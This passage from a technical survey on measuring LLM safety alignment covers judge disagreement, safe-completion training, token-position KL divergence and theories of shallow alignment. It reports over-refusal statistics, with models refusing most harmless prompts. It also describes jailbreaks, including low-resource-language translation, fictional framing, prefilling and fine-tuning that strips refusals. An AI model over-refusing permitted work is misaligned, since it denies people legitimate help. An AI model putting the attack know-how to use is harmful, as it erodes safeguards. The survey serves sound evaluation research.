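Zhou and colleagues compared eight evaluators. On the unaltered replies, all eight gave the same verdict only 55.5% of the time. Agreement between any two ranged from 59.9% to 94.2%, and the lowest figure was due to one of the evaluators being a phrase list.

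With this much disagreement, the choice of judge can decide which attack looks strongest. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three models. Translating requests into less widely used languages had the highest success rate of any attack according to phrase matching (96.0%), but the lowest according to a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions (2.7%). They read 50 of the final replies from one model and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

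Neither kind of judge is always stricter. A fine-tuned classifier scored translation at 62.7%, far above the Qwen3 judge, but scored an attack based on fictional scenes at zero, compared with 37.3% from the Qwen3 judge. Only human labels can show which is right. *EvalSafetyGap* also notes that organisations use different judges, allow different numbers of attempts and report results differently, so safety figures from different developers are hard to compare.

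### Safe replies that are not refusals

Judges also sometimes wrongly flag safe replies that do more than refuse. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take audio input, compared its judge's labels with human labels on 500 replies. The judge missed 3 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 harmless ones (14%). All 43 began with a clear refusal, then gave related but harmless information, such as why the request was dangerous, how to prevent the harm or what the user could do instead.

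Developers now train models to write replies of this kind. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Its example is a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned either to comply or to refuse, answered in full, but it refused when the request for the same information sounded more suspicious. GPT-5 declined to give the figures but referred the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

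Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning, two reward models score the final reply from 0 to 1, one for safety ($s$) and one for helpfulness ($h$), and the model's reward is the product:

$$\text{reward} = h \times s.$$

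A dangerous answer with $s = 0$ gets a combined score of 0, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but gets a low combined score because $h$ is low. A reply that withholds the dangerous details and suggests a good alternative might have $h = 0.7$ and $s = 1$, for a combined score of 0.7. Because $h$ and $s$ cover the whole final reply, a model gains nothing by opening with a refusal and then giving the harmful details.

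Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. A reasoning model graded GPT-5's replies as safe more often, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, so a controlled comparison is better evidence about the method. OpenAI trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training improved safety on prompts with unclear intent and left it about the same on malicious ones, where the average helpfulness of the safe replies rose by more than one point on a four-point scale.

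Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies as safe and 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

GPT-5's remaining unsafe replies were also less severe than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A harmful-response rate that counts every unsafe reply equally would not show this improvement.

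The refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of safety. A model that replaces bare refusals with safe, useful answers will refuse less often without becoming more dangerous. Many of its replies will also decline and help at the same time, so a judge that must choose between "refused" and "complied" will label them inconsistently. It is better to check whether the reply contains harmful help and score its usefulness separately. With *ALTSTEER* (2026), which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, the model still refuses harmful requests but adds explanations and constructive alternatives.

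### Over-refusal

*RefusalBench* (2026) shows with its biology prompts that a refusal rate can be misleading without the over-refusal rate. In the baseline test, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of all prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6% and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6%. But Opus 4.7 also refused 91.7% of the harmless prompts, so its high overall rate is little evidence that it can tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones. Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7% of the harmless prompts. The percentages for harmless prompts are uncertain because there were only 12 of them, each asked five times, but the gap between the two models is wide.

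XSTest and OR-Bench are two commonly used general benchmarks for over-refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes XSTest as a set of 250 handwritten safe prompts and OR-Bench as an extension of the idea to 80,000 prompts in ten categories. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses subsets of both. A judge model labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and both kinds of refusal count towards the over-refusal rate. If indirect refusals didn't count, a model could lower its rate by evading questions without openly refusing them.

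These benchmarks are becoming too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found that the older over-refusal sets were close to saturated, which leaves little room to tell current models apart. The paper's scoring rules are worth copying. It counts a reply as a refusal only if two judges from different model families agree, and it puts blocks by a provider's separate safety filter in their own category because they don't come from the model.

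A model that does well on general benchmarks may still refuse too often in a particular field. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* put harmless questions in a criminal-law setting to small models that a court or law firm could run on its own computers. Telling the models that the request came with legal authority made them refuse more often. An evaluator should therefore include harmless requests from the field where people will use the model.

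### How false positives distort a low rate

When a model is already fairly safe, a judge's false positives can outnumber the harmful replies it finds. Take a model that gives harmful replies to 1% of harmful requests, and a judge that catches every harmful reply but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 replies, 100 are harmful and 9,900 are not. The judge flags all 100 and another 495 by mistake, so it reports a rate of

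$$0.01 \times 1 + 0.99 \times 0.05 = 0.0595,$$

or about 6%. Only 100 of the 595 flagged replies, or 17%, are really harmful.

The error also makes progress look smaller. If the true rate had been 2% before an improvement in training, the judge would have reported 6.9%. The improvement would have halved the number of harmful replies, but the reported rate would have fallen by only about 14%.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. If $p$ is the reported rate, $d$ the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and $f$ its false-positive rate, then

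$$\text{true rate} = \frac{p - f}{d - f}.$$

Here this gives (0.0595 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05), or 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate $f$. An evaluator who believed that $f$ was 4% instead of 5% would get 2%, twice the correct figure. Estimating $f$ this precisely requires people to label many harmless replies. These replies should come from the model under test, because judges make different errors on different models.

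Multiplying the reported rate by precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, also gives the right answer here, because 5.95% × 17% is about 1%. But precision depends on how common harmful replies are. The same judge would have a precision of 90% on a model with a true rate of 30%. Applying that precision to the safer model would give 5.3% instead of 1%.

For a model this safe, the simplest approach may be to have people read every flagged reply. They would read 595 replies instead of 10,000 and remove the false positives. They would still need to read a sample of the unflagged replies, because no real judge catches every harmful reply.

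Models A and B in the worked example each gave a harmful reply 0.09% of the time, so even a perfect judge would not tell them apart. The judge above would raise about 55 false alarms for every harmful reply from either model. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can instead compare the models position by position.

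## Measuring what safety training changed at each position

Plotting KL divergence by token position would distinguish Model A from Model B in the worked example. A's divergence would drop to zero after the first token because its training changed nothing at later positions, while B's would stay above zero.

### Building the profile

The evaluator pairs each harmful request with a harmful answer and gives the same text to both models. At each position in the answer, both models compute probabilities for the next token from the request and the answer so far, and the evaluator calculates the KL divergence between the two distributions. Neither model generates text, so the next position always follows the supplied answer, even if the models gave its next token a low probability. Because the whole text is available in advance, a single pass through each model covers every position.

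The last step is to average over the answers. *SAVeR²* gives the formula in full:

$$\overline{D}(k) = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S_k} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big).$$

Here $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$, and $S_k$ is the set of pairs whose answer has at least $k$ tokens. Short answers drop out as $k$ grows, so the right-hand end of a profile depends on fewer, longer answers. A bend there may only reflect the change in the sample. An evaluator can avoid this by using only answers that reach the last position plotted.

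Qi and colleagues applied the method to HEx-PHI, their benchmark of 330 harmful requests, using harmful answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. Bach and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. The remaining divergence means that training had also changed the later probabilities to some extent.

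### A calculation with two outcomes

Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, but two outcomes are enough to show how the numbers arise. Suppose that at any position a model either refuses or complies with the request.

| | Aligned model: refuse / comply | Base model: refuse / comply | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.30 / 0.70 | 1.14 |
| Later, inside a harmful answer | 0.05 / 0.95 | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.016 |

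With natural logarithms, which give a result in units called nats, the first row is

$$0.99 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.30} + 0.01 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.70} = 1.182 - 0.042 = 1.14,$$

and the second is

$$0.05 \ln\frac{0.05}{0.02} + 0.95 \ln\frac{0.95}{0.98} = 0.046 - 0.030 = 0.016.$$

The earlier divergence is about 70 times the later one, so the later one would be almost invisible on a plot of both. But a small divergence can matter if it continues over many positions. If the later probabilities held at each of 20 consecutive positions, the aligned model would break off the harmful answer with probability 64% and the base model with probability 33%. A low tail that runs for hundreds of tokens is therefore worth plotting on its own scale.

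### Direction, text and reference model

Three choices affect the result, and a published profile is hard to interpret without them.

The first is the direction of the divergence. Qi and colleagues average over the aligned model's probabilities. Averaging over the base model's probabilities instead changes the two figures in the table to 2.62 and 0.012, so the first figure is more than 200 times the second. The same models' alignment then looks about three times as concentrated. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the mean of the two directions, which removes the choice, but its figures can't be compared with those of Qi and colleagues.

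The choice of text on which to compare the models matters even more. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) has the aligned model write the responses and looks for tokens to which it gives much more probability than the base model does. This is a sensible way to find the words that a model relies on when it refuses, but a poor way to measure depth, because a base model given the start of a refusal tends to continue it. The two models may then assign similar probabilities to the rest of the refusal, even if the aligned one would also have stopped partway through a harmful answer. To find out whether training affected the later part of a harmful answer, the evaluator has to score a harmful answer with both models.

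The source of that answer also affects the profile. GPT-3.5 Turbo may write answers that Llama and Gemma would be unlikely to produce, in which case the profile describes both models on somewhat unfamiliar text. Sampling answers from the base model avoids this problem, but the answers then differ between base models, which makes model families harder to compare.

The third choice is the reference model. A pretrained base model differs from its chat version in style as well as safety. For one analysis, Bach and colleagues compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the base version of Llama 3.1, a later release, so some of the difference may not come from post-training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* takes chat models with their refusal behaviour removed and trains them for safety again. This isolates safety training much better because the reference model already writes like an assistant,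 but the results are not comparable with those measured from a pretrained base.

### Per-token suppression

KL divergence also doesn't show whether training made refusal more or less likely. In the second row of the table, training raised the probability of refusing from 0.02 to 0.05. If training had instead lowered it to 0.001, the divergence would have been the same, 0.016, even though the model would have become less safe.

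Per-token suppression, the log-probability that alignment takes away from each token of an unsafe response, does have a sign:

$$\delta(t) = \log P_{\text{unaligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

If "comply" is the unsafe token in the example, its suppression is 4.25 at position 1 and 0.031 at the later position. For the model that became less likely to refuse, the suppression is −0.019. When the base model writes the responses, the average suppression at a position estimates the KL divergence weighted by the base model's probabilities.

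*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* measured suppression on 200 unsafe responses, up to position 128, in models from three families. Over positions 20 to 100, suppression averaged 3.3 for the baseline, ordinary DPO, and 9.0 for the paper's own method, which presents the preference pairs in order of difficulty, in three stages. These values are natural logarithms, so a suppression of 3.3 makes a token 27 times less likely and one of 9.0 makes it about 8,100 times less likely. Training clearly had an effect well past the opening in both cases.

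It is less clear how much safer that makes the models. DPO trains a model to give rejected responses less probability, and the 200 responses were rejected ones from a held-out part of the same dataset, so a high score partly reflects the training objective. The staged method also resets the model that DPO uses as its anchor after each stage, which lets the trained model move further from its starting point. Finally, suppression applies to one exact wording, so a model can give that wording very little probability and still express the same content in other words.

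The paper's behavioural results suggest that suppression and resistance to attack rise together, though not in proportion. The staged method roughly tripled total suppression in all three model families, but on LLaMA-3-8B it reduced the success rate of a prefilling attack only from 41.6% to 29.1%.

A useful control would be to compute the same measure on good answers to harmless requests. If the tokens in those answers had lost nearly as much probability, the model would have drifted in general, and the suppression of unsafe text would be weak evidence of safety.

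### Base-favoured tokens

Both measures so far reduce each position to one number. Bach and colleagues wanted to know which tokens account for the difference, so they list the tokens that are still more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. They call these base-favoured tokens. In practice, they subtract the aligned model's score for each token from the base model's and keep the tokens with the largest differences, typically the top 100.

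Finding some base-favoured tokens means little, because probabilities add up to one, so any two distributions that differ must each favour some tokens. Comparing kinds of request is more informative. Over the first three positions, Bach and colleagues counted 45 base-favoured tokens for harmful requests with an adversarial opening and 30 for harmless instructions. From position 15 on, the counts were 35 and 25.

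Bach and colleagues interpret the later tokens as places where safety training was incomplete because the training signal was weak. But the counts are highest at the start, where the divergence shows that training changed the model most. They attribute these early counts to conflict during training. Both explanations may be right, but then a high count can occur with either a large change or a small one, so the count can't measure depth unless it is read together with the divergence.

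Most of the tokens are also not dangerous words. The most frequent is an end-of-text marker, followed by brackets, line breaks, quotation marks and dots. Bach and colleagues conclude that safety training shifts the whole distribution, including punctuation and layout. A simpler explanation for many of these tokens is that base models produce text resembling web pages, while chat models produce assistant-style replies.

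Bach and colleagues then tested whether the tokens matter by penalising them as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated replies, in proportion to how strongly the base model favoured them. The success rate of a four-token prefilling attack fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most capability scores moved by less than two points. This is good evidence that the difference between the aligned and base models contains a usable safety signal even after a harmful opening. It does not show that the signal comes from the punctuation, because the penalty amplifies every difference between the aligned model and its base.

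The same intervention raised the divergence from the base model to between 10 and 6 over the first 20 positions, compared with 1.8 to 0.5 before. Bach and colleagues present this as a sign of sustained alignment. But the penalty is designed to push the model away from its base, so the divergence had to rise. Only the attack results show that the change made the model safer.

### How much a change to the last layer can explain

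Another way to examine the difference is to test how simple a change can reproduce it. The last layer of a language model is a matrix that turns the network's internal state into a score for each token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) added a trainable adjustment to this matrix in base Llama-2 models, left every earlier layer unchanged, and trained the adjustment to imitate the chat version's probabilities. They called whatever the adjustment could reproduce superficial knowledge, because the adjustment changes the choice of words without changing how the network processes the text.

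| | Base 7B | Base 7B with adjusted last layer | Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies, AdvBench | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answers, grade-school maths | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| True and informative answers, TruthfulQA | 34% | 66% | 68% |

The adjustment reproduced the entire safety gain, nearly all of the truthfulness gain and about half of the maths gain. In the 13B model, it also removed all the harmful replies but recovered only about two thirds of the truthfulness gain.

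Chen and colleagues also plotted divergence from the chat model at each token position for 100 test samples. Before the adjustment, the divergence was greatest over roughly the first ten tokens. Afterwards, it was close to zero for those tokens but remained above zero later in the response. The early change is therefore large but simple, and the later change is harder to imitate.

In a further test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat until it gave harmful replies to 96% of AdvBench requests. They then applied a linear correction, learned from the original models, to its output scores, which reduced the rate to 8%.

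Neither safety result shows that the adjusted models were safe beyond the opening. AdvBench consists of plain requests, so a model that has learned only to open with a refusal can score a perfect 0%. The researchers also trained the adjustment on 421 AdvBench questions, so the test requests closely resembled the training ones. The experiment does show that a linear change to the final layer is enough for a perfect score on plain requests.

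The remaining later divergence can also reflect differences in ability, so it shouldn't be treated as deep safety. In one example, the adjusted base model set out a maths problem just as the chat model did but got the final addition wrong, so part of the difference between the models at that point was in arithmetic.

### Change, style and safety

A profile with high divergence shows only that the two models differ. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six training steps raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. The divergence between the fine-tuned model and the original chat model was again largest over the first few tokens. The profile of a model losing its refusals can therefore look much like that of a model learning to refuse. *DataShield* (2026), which filters fine-tuning data, treats low divergence as good because it uses the aligned model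 as its reference. A fine-tuned model that stays close to that reference on harmful requests has probably kept its safety training.

Differences in style also add to the divergence. Suppose that, at the later position in the two-outcome example, a reply can comply with either a numbered list or plain text. When complying, the aligned model chooses the list 90% of the time and the base model 50%. The divergence between these format choices is 0.368. Multiplying it by the aligned model's 0.95 probability of complying adds 0.35 to the original divergence of 0.016. About 96% of the total of 0.37 then comes from layout, and an evaluator who saw only the total could easily mistake it for deep alignment.

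Qi and colleagues note that Llama-2-7B-Chat assigns very high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when a request is harmless, so a high divergence at the first token is not specific to refusals.

In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the divergence is unrelated to safety. They compared reasoning models with and without an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence. They then sorted these high-divergence positions by each version's most likely token. For example, they counted a change from "The" to "Wait" as relevant to safety, but not a change of punctuation. By this classification, 71.0% of the high-divergence tokens were irrelevant to safety, and these tokens accounted for 51.7% of the divergence.

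That share is probably too high. Liu and colleagues count a position as irrelevant whenever both versions have the same most likely token, even if the instruction made the model much less confident in it. For example, a position where the probability of the next harmful word fell from 0.99 to 0.60 would count as irrelevant. The figures also describe the effect of a prompt, and training might produce different proportions. Still, when Liu and colleagues trained models on only the safety-relevant tokens and shortened the training replies, those models did better on both safety and reasoning than models trained on every token, so the classification must have kept much of what matters.

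Part of a token's divergence may come from where it tends to appear. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* separates the effect of position from that of the token itself, using the first 512 positions of 500 replies to harmful prompts. For example, if the divergence averages 0.9 where the word "However" appears and 0.6 for all tokens at those positions, the word's own contribution is 0.3. Without this correction, any word that usually comes early in a reply would look important for safety.

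Evidence also links divergence to safety. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) studies models trained to imitate the reasoning of a safer model, and finds that their average divergence from the base model was clearly lower over unsafe responses than over safe ones. This suggests that unsafe responses come from behaviors the base model already had, and makes divergence a promising way to choose the safest of several responses from one model. A model with higher divergence than another isn't necessarily safer, because its style may have changed more from that of its base model.

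### Sustained or concentrated divergence

Papers that propose new training methods often use the profile as evidence of depth. After Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, its divergence from the base model increased markedly at the later tokens of harmful answers. The same model also became much better at recovering from unsafe openings, which supports the interpretation in this case.

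*SAVeR²* relies on a similar profile for reasoning models. Its aligned model shows high, sustained divergence on a safety dataset and very low divergence on a general one, which the paper interprets as evidence of a deep change that leaves general reasoning alone. The general dataset is a good control and rules out a change of style across all topics, but not a new style that appears only with harmful requests. *SAVeR²* teaches its models to assess a request, identify and justify the concern, refuse, and suggest an alternative, and a response with that structure would differ from the base model's throughout. A better test would use harmless requests that resemble harmful ones as the control, and measure divergence on harmful answers to the harmful requests.

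Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SHALLOWDEFEND*, take nearly the opposite view of concentration. They argue that if a short stretch of text determines how the rest of the reply goes, training should make good use of it. Their models first write an assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. The divergence between the trained model and the same model with only the prompt is spread across the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

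That profile is shallow by the standard of *SAVeR²*, but the models became much safer in conversations where an attacker spreads a harmful request over several turns. Training with a reward that checked only the decision raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average share of safe replies on five benchmarks of such conversations from 59.9% to 90.4%. It also raised over-refusal on XSTest from 10.0% to 20.4%.

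The profile itself only weakly supports Ma and colleagues' explanation. They scored fixed replies written by the base model, then marked on the plot where the decision usually falls in the trained model's own output. The peak is at that position, but the scored replies contain neither an assessment nor a decision.

Their direct test, on 104 held-out conversations, is more convincing. They replaced the model's decision to refuse or comply with their own and let it write the reply. With a forced "refuse", even the untrained models were perfectly safe. With a forced "comply", the untrained models became far less safe, but every trained model remained much safer than its untrained counterpart. Training must therefore have changed what the models write after the decision, even though the measured divergence had faded by then. Models that diverge little on one set of texts may still differ in other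 contexts.

The disagreement is partly about what the attacker can control. Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who controls only the user's messages, and against that attacker a reliable decision near the start of the reply may be enough. Anyone who can write part of the reply or download the weights can get past that decision, so protection later in the reply matters a great deal. *SHALLOWDEFEND* found that training improved this later protection substantially on Llama but only marginally on Qwen3-8B.

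Low divergence at the later tokens of harmful answers is therefore good evidence that training barely changed the model's behaviour on those texts, which is the second half of Lyu and colleagues' formal definition of shallow alignment. High divergence at those tokens is weaker evidence of the opposite. It justifies a claim of deeper safety only when the divergence is much lower on similar harmless requests, training has made the unsafe tokens less likely, and the model stops when an evaluator starts it on a harmful answer.

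### What access the method requires

All of these measurements require probabilities from both the aligned model and a reference model. Computing exact KL divergence or finding base-favoured tokens requires the whole distribution at every position, and the two models must share a vocabulary. An interface that returns only the few most likely tokens is not enough, because they may no longer include the token that training suppressed. Measuring suppression requires only the probability of each token in a supplied answer, but the interface must accept that answer as text to score.

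Anyone can run these comparisons on an open-weight model if the developer has also published the base model. For a closed model, usually only the developer can, so an outside evaluator needs special access or has to rely on the developer's figures. The developer should report those figures with the direction of the divergence, the source of the scored answers, the exact reference model, and the divergence at each position for harmless requests.

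## Why training concentrates on the opening tokens

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the early peak in divergence. These explanations differ on which kinds of training can affect later tokens, so which one is correct affects how much to trust a developer's claim of deep alignment.

Qi and colleagues give an informal explanation. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies people wrote, and people do not naturally write a refusal that begins halfway through a harmful answer. In RLHF, the model is rewarded for replies it generates. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would follow one.

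Some reinforcement learning algorithms go further and skip such requests. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses DAPO, which samples a group of replies to each prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards. If every reply scores well, DAPO discards the prompt because there are no differences to learn from. Model A in the worked example gives a harmful reply 0.09% of the time. With groups of 16 replies, 98.6% of its groups would contain no harmful reply, and the model would learn nothing about safety from them.

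### Harm information

Young turns the informal argument into mathematics. The analysis covers training that minimises expected harm on the model's own replies, plus a penalty for KL divergence from the base model. A harm function gives each finished reply a score from 0 to 1. Partway through a reply, the expected harm is the average score over all the ways the model might finish it:

$$h_t = E[\text{Harm}(y) \mid y_1, \dots, y_t].$$

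Each new token can raise or lower this expectation. Young defines the harm information at position $t$ as the average squared change:

$$I_t = E\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big].$$

The changes average to zero, because $h_{t-1}$ already takes every possible next token into account, so $I_t$ is the variance of the change. Changes at different positions are also uncorrelated. The harm information summed over the whole reply therefore equals the total variance of the harm score.

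Take a model that refuses from the first token with probability 0.9 and otherwise always causes harm. Its expected harm is 0.1 before it writes anything. A refusal lowers this by 0.1 to zero, and a bad start raises it by 0.9 to one, so

$$I_1 = 0.9 \times 0.1^2 + 0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.09.$$

The second token changes nothing, so $I_2 = 0$.

Now suppose that half of the bad starts recover at the second token. Expected harm begins at 0.05, falls to 0 after a refusal and rises to 0.5 after a bad start:

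$$I_1 = 0.9 \times 0.05^2 + 0.1 \times 0.45^2 = 0.0225.$$

After a bad start, the second token moves expected harm from 0.5 to either 0 or 1. A tenth of replies start badly, so $I_2 = 0.1 \times 0.5^2 = 0.025$. $I_1$ and $I_2$ add up to 0.0475, the variance of an outcome that happens 5% of the time (0.05 × 0.95). The second token now carries slightly more information about harm than the first, even though it affects harm in only one reply in ten.

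The same calculation distinguishes Models A and B if we treat everything after the first token as one step. Both have a total variance of about 0.0009, but 90% of the harm information in Model A is at the first token, while 97% of it in Model B, which usually recovers from a bad start, comes later. Harm information therefore depends on how the model behaves, and a model that can recover has more of it late in the reply.

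### The gradient and the harm horizon

Training changes the weights by following the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change in each weight would change the objective. Young shows that the gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions:

$$\nabla_\theta E[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t E\Big[\text{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

The covariance at each position measures whether increasing a weight makes tokens that raise expected harm more likely. If it does, training decreases the weight. If expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing to the weight's update.

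In the example where half of the bad starts recover, suppose that one adjustable score sets the log-odds of a bad start and another sets the log-odds of continuing harmfully after one. The gradient of the probability of harm is 0.045 with respect to the first score and 0.025 with respect to the second. If bad starts always end in harm, the second gradient is zero.

Situations that the model rarely reaches also have little influence on training, because the formula averages over the model's own replies. If training cuts bad starts from one reply in ten to one in a thousand, the gradient at the second token falls from 0.025 to 0.00025, even though the model still recovers from half of the bad starts. Qi and colleagues make this argument informally.

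The harm horizon is the smallest position $k$ at which the first $k$ tokens completely determine the harm score. Harm information and the gradient are both zero beyond this position. Young concludes that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment when the horizon is short, however well the optimisation works.

An exact horizon is an idealisation. As Young notes, a language model gives every token some probability, so there is always a small chance that a harmful opening leads into a refusal. If the harm function is applied to the whole reply and scores that refusal as safe, the opening has not fully determined the score. Young also proves a result for this case: the size of the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of that position's harm information, so late positions get a weak signal rather than none.

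The horizon also depends on the person or model scoring the reply. If a reward model's score depends mainly on the first sentence, the horizon is short, even when the rest of the reply could still turn out harmful or harmless. Scoring the whole reply and penalising those that refuse and then help provides a training signal for the later tokens too.

### Text that the model can already predict

Lyu and colleagues attribute the same pattern to autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue whatever it has begun, and their explanation does not refer to harm. After "I cannot help with", a base model already predicts the rest of a refusal, so training on that text changes the model little.

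In supervised fine-tuning, if the model gives the correct next token probability $p$, the size of the gradient on that token's score is proportional to $1 - p$. The gradient is therefore 99 times larger for a refusal opening with probability 0.01 than for a later token with probability 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model gives each later token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient from those positions is at most of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. They extend the result to DPO and to many training steps, if the learning rate is small enough to limit the total change.

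Real models are far less certain of the next token than the proof assumes. On 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, the base models gave the next token an average probability of roughly 0.5 after the first few positions. Part of the proof bounds a squared sensitivity by $2\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$ that bound is 1, which holds for any distribution, so the theorem does not constrain a model with these probabilities. Lyu and colleagues present the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for an exact word when many others would do. The softer version is plausible, but it predicts a signal at later tokens perhaps half as strong as at the opening, rather than almost none.

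In supervised fine-tuning, even a strong training signal on the later tokens would not teach the model to recover from a harmful opening. In ordinary refusal examples, those tokens always follow the start of a refusal, so the model only gets better at continuing a refusal it has already begun.

DPO is different because it also trains on the harmful reply and lowers the probability of its tokens. But a single factor scales the whole DPO update, and it shrinks as the model learns to prefer the refusal to the harmful reply. The factor starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.05 once DPO's reward margin between the two replies reaches 3. In principle, a model can reach that margin by changing only the opening tokens, after which training updates every position at about a tenth of the original rate.

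In practice, DPO does provide some training signal on later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports that ordinary DPO still suppressed unsafe tokens well past the opening.

### Signal decay along the sequence

Bach and colleagues attribute the concentration to token position itself. They argue that early tokens receive strong gradients because their dependency chains are short, while a later token's gradient is diluted as it passes through a longer context. They add that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the computations at early positions receive gradient from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only to its own term.

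This is the weakest of the explanations. In a transformer, the loss at each position can reach the weights, which all positions share, directly through the same number of layers. Early positions do receive gradient from the loss at later positions, but that gradient serves to improve the later predictions. Pretraining uses the same kind of next-token loss and produces models that predict text well thousands of tokens into a document.

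Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position but report KL divergence and base-favoured tokens instead. Both results are consistent with gradients shrinking at later positions, but they would look much the same if later tokens changed little for some other reason.

Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful answers. Both the loss and the gradient were largest over the first few tokens. The aligned model had learned to avoid harmful openings, so it gave those tokens the lowest probability. Because the early tokens were also the least probable, the experiment can't show whether their position or their low probability made the gradients large.

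### Telling the explanations apart

All three accounts predict that ordinary safety training changes the opening tokens most. They differ in the cause they propose, the training methods they cover, and what would bring a training signal to later tokens.

| | Why late tokens change little | Training covered | What would produce a late signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | The opening has already determined the harm | Rewards on the model's own replies | Replies whose harm is still undecided late on |
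| Lyu and colleagues | The model already expects them | Supervised fine-tuning and DPO | Late tokens that surprise the model |
| Bach and colleagues | The gradient weakens with position | All next-token training | Extra weight on late positions |

The first two accounts are compatible because they describe different training methods, and a developer may use both. Researchers could distinguish them by looking at positions where the wording is uncertain but the harm is not, such as a choice between two equally harmful phrasings. Training on expected harm should not affect that choice, while supervised fine-tuning should still make the model favor whichever phrasing appears in the training examples.

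To test whether the effect of training decays with position, researchers could train a model to begin every reply with 50 neutral tokens, such as a restatement of the request, before refusing or complying. If learning depends on how surprising a token is, or on whether the reply could still turn out harmful, the largest change should appear around token 51. If it depends on position, the change there should be much weaker than it would be if the model made the decision at the start.

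Ma and colleagues came close to running this test, since their models write a decision before replying and the change from training peaked near that decision. When they updated the model only on tokens up to the decision, it still resisted attacks better, though it also over-refused somewhat more. This fits the idea that learning happens where the model settles the outcome, and it is hard to explain by position alone.

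A more direct comparison would place the same refusal at token 1 and at token 50 of a harmful answer, adjust for the probability the model assigns to it at each position, and measure the gradients. Training on recovery examples shows that models can learn from refusals placed after a harmful opening, so any decay in the gradient with position is too small to prevent this learning.

### Can standard training produce depth?

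Young's claim that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment depends on two assumptions. The first is that, in the model's own replies, an early prefix determines how harmful the reply is. The second, which is used in the main results on the trained model, is that each position has its own parameters.

Peng and colleagues show what can happen when the first assumption fails. They trained two reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They tested the models on 313 harmful requests, starting the models' reasoning with 200 words of unsafe reasoning from a weaker model, and had GPT-4o judge the final answers.

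| Safe answers after an unsafe start | Original model | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training that includes unsafe starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model based on Llama | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| 14B model based on Qwen | 49.2% | 80.5% | 98.1% |

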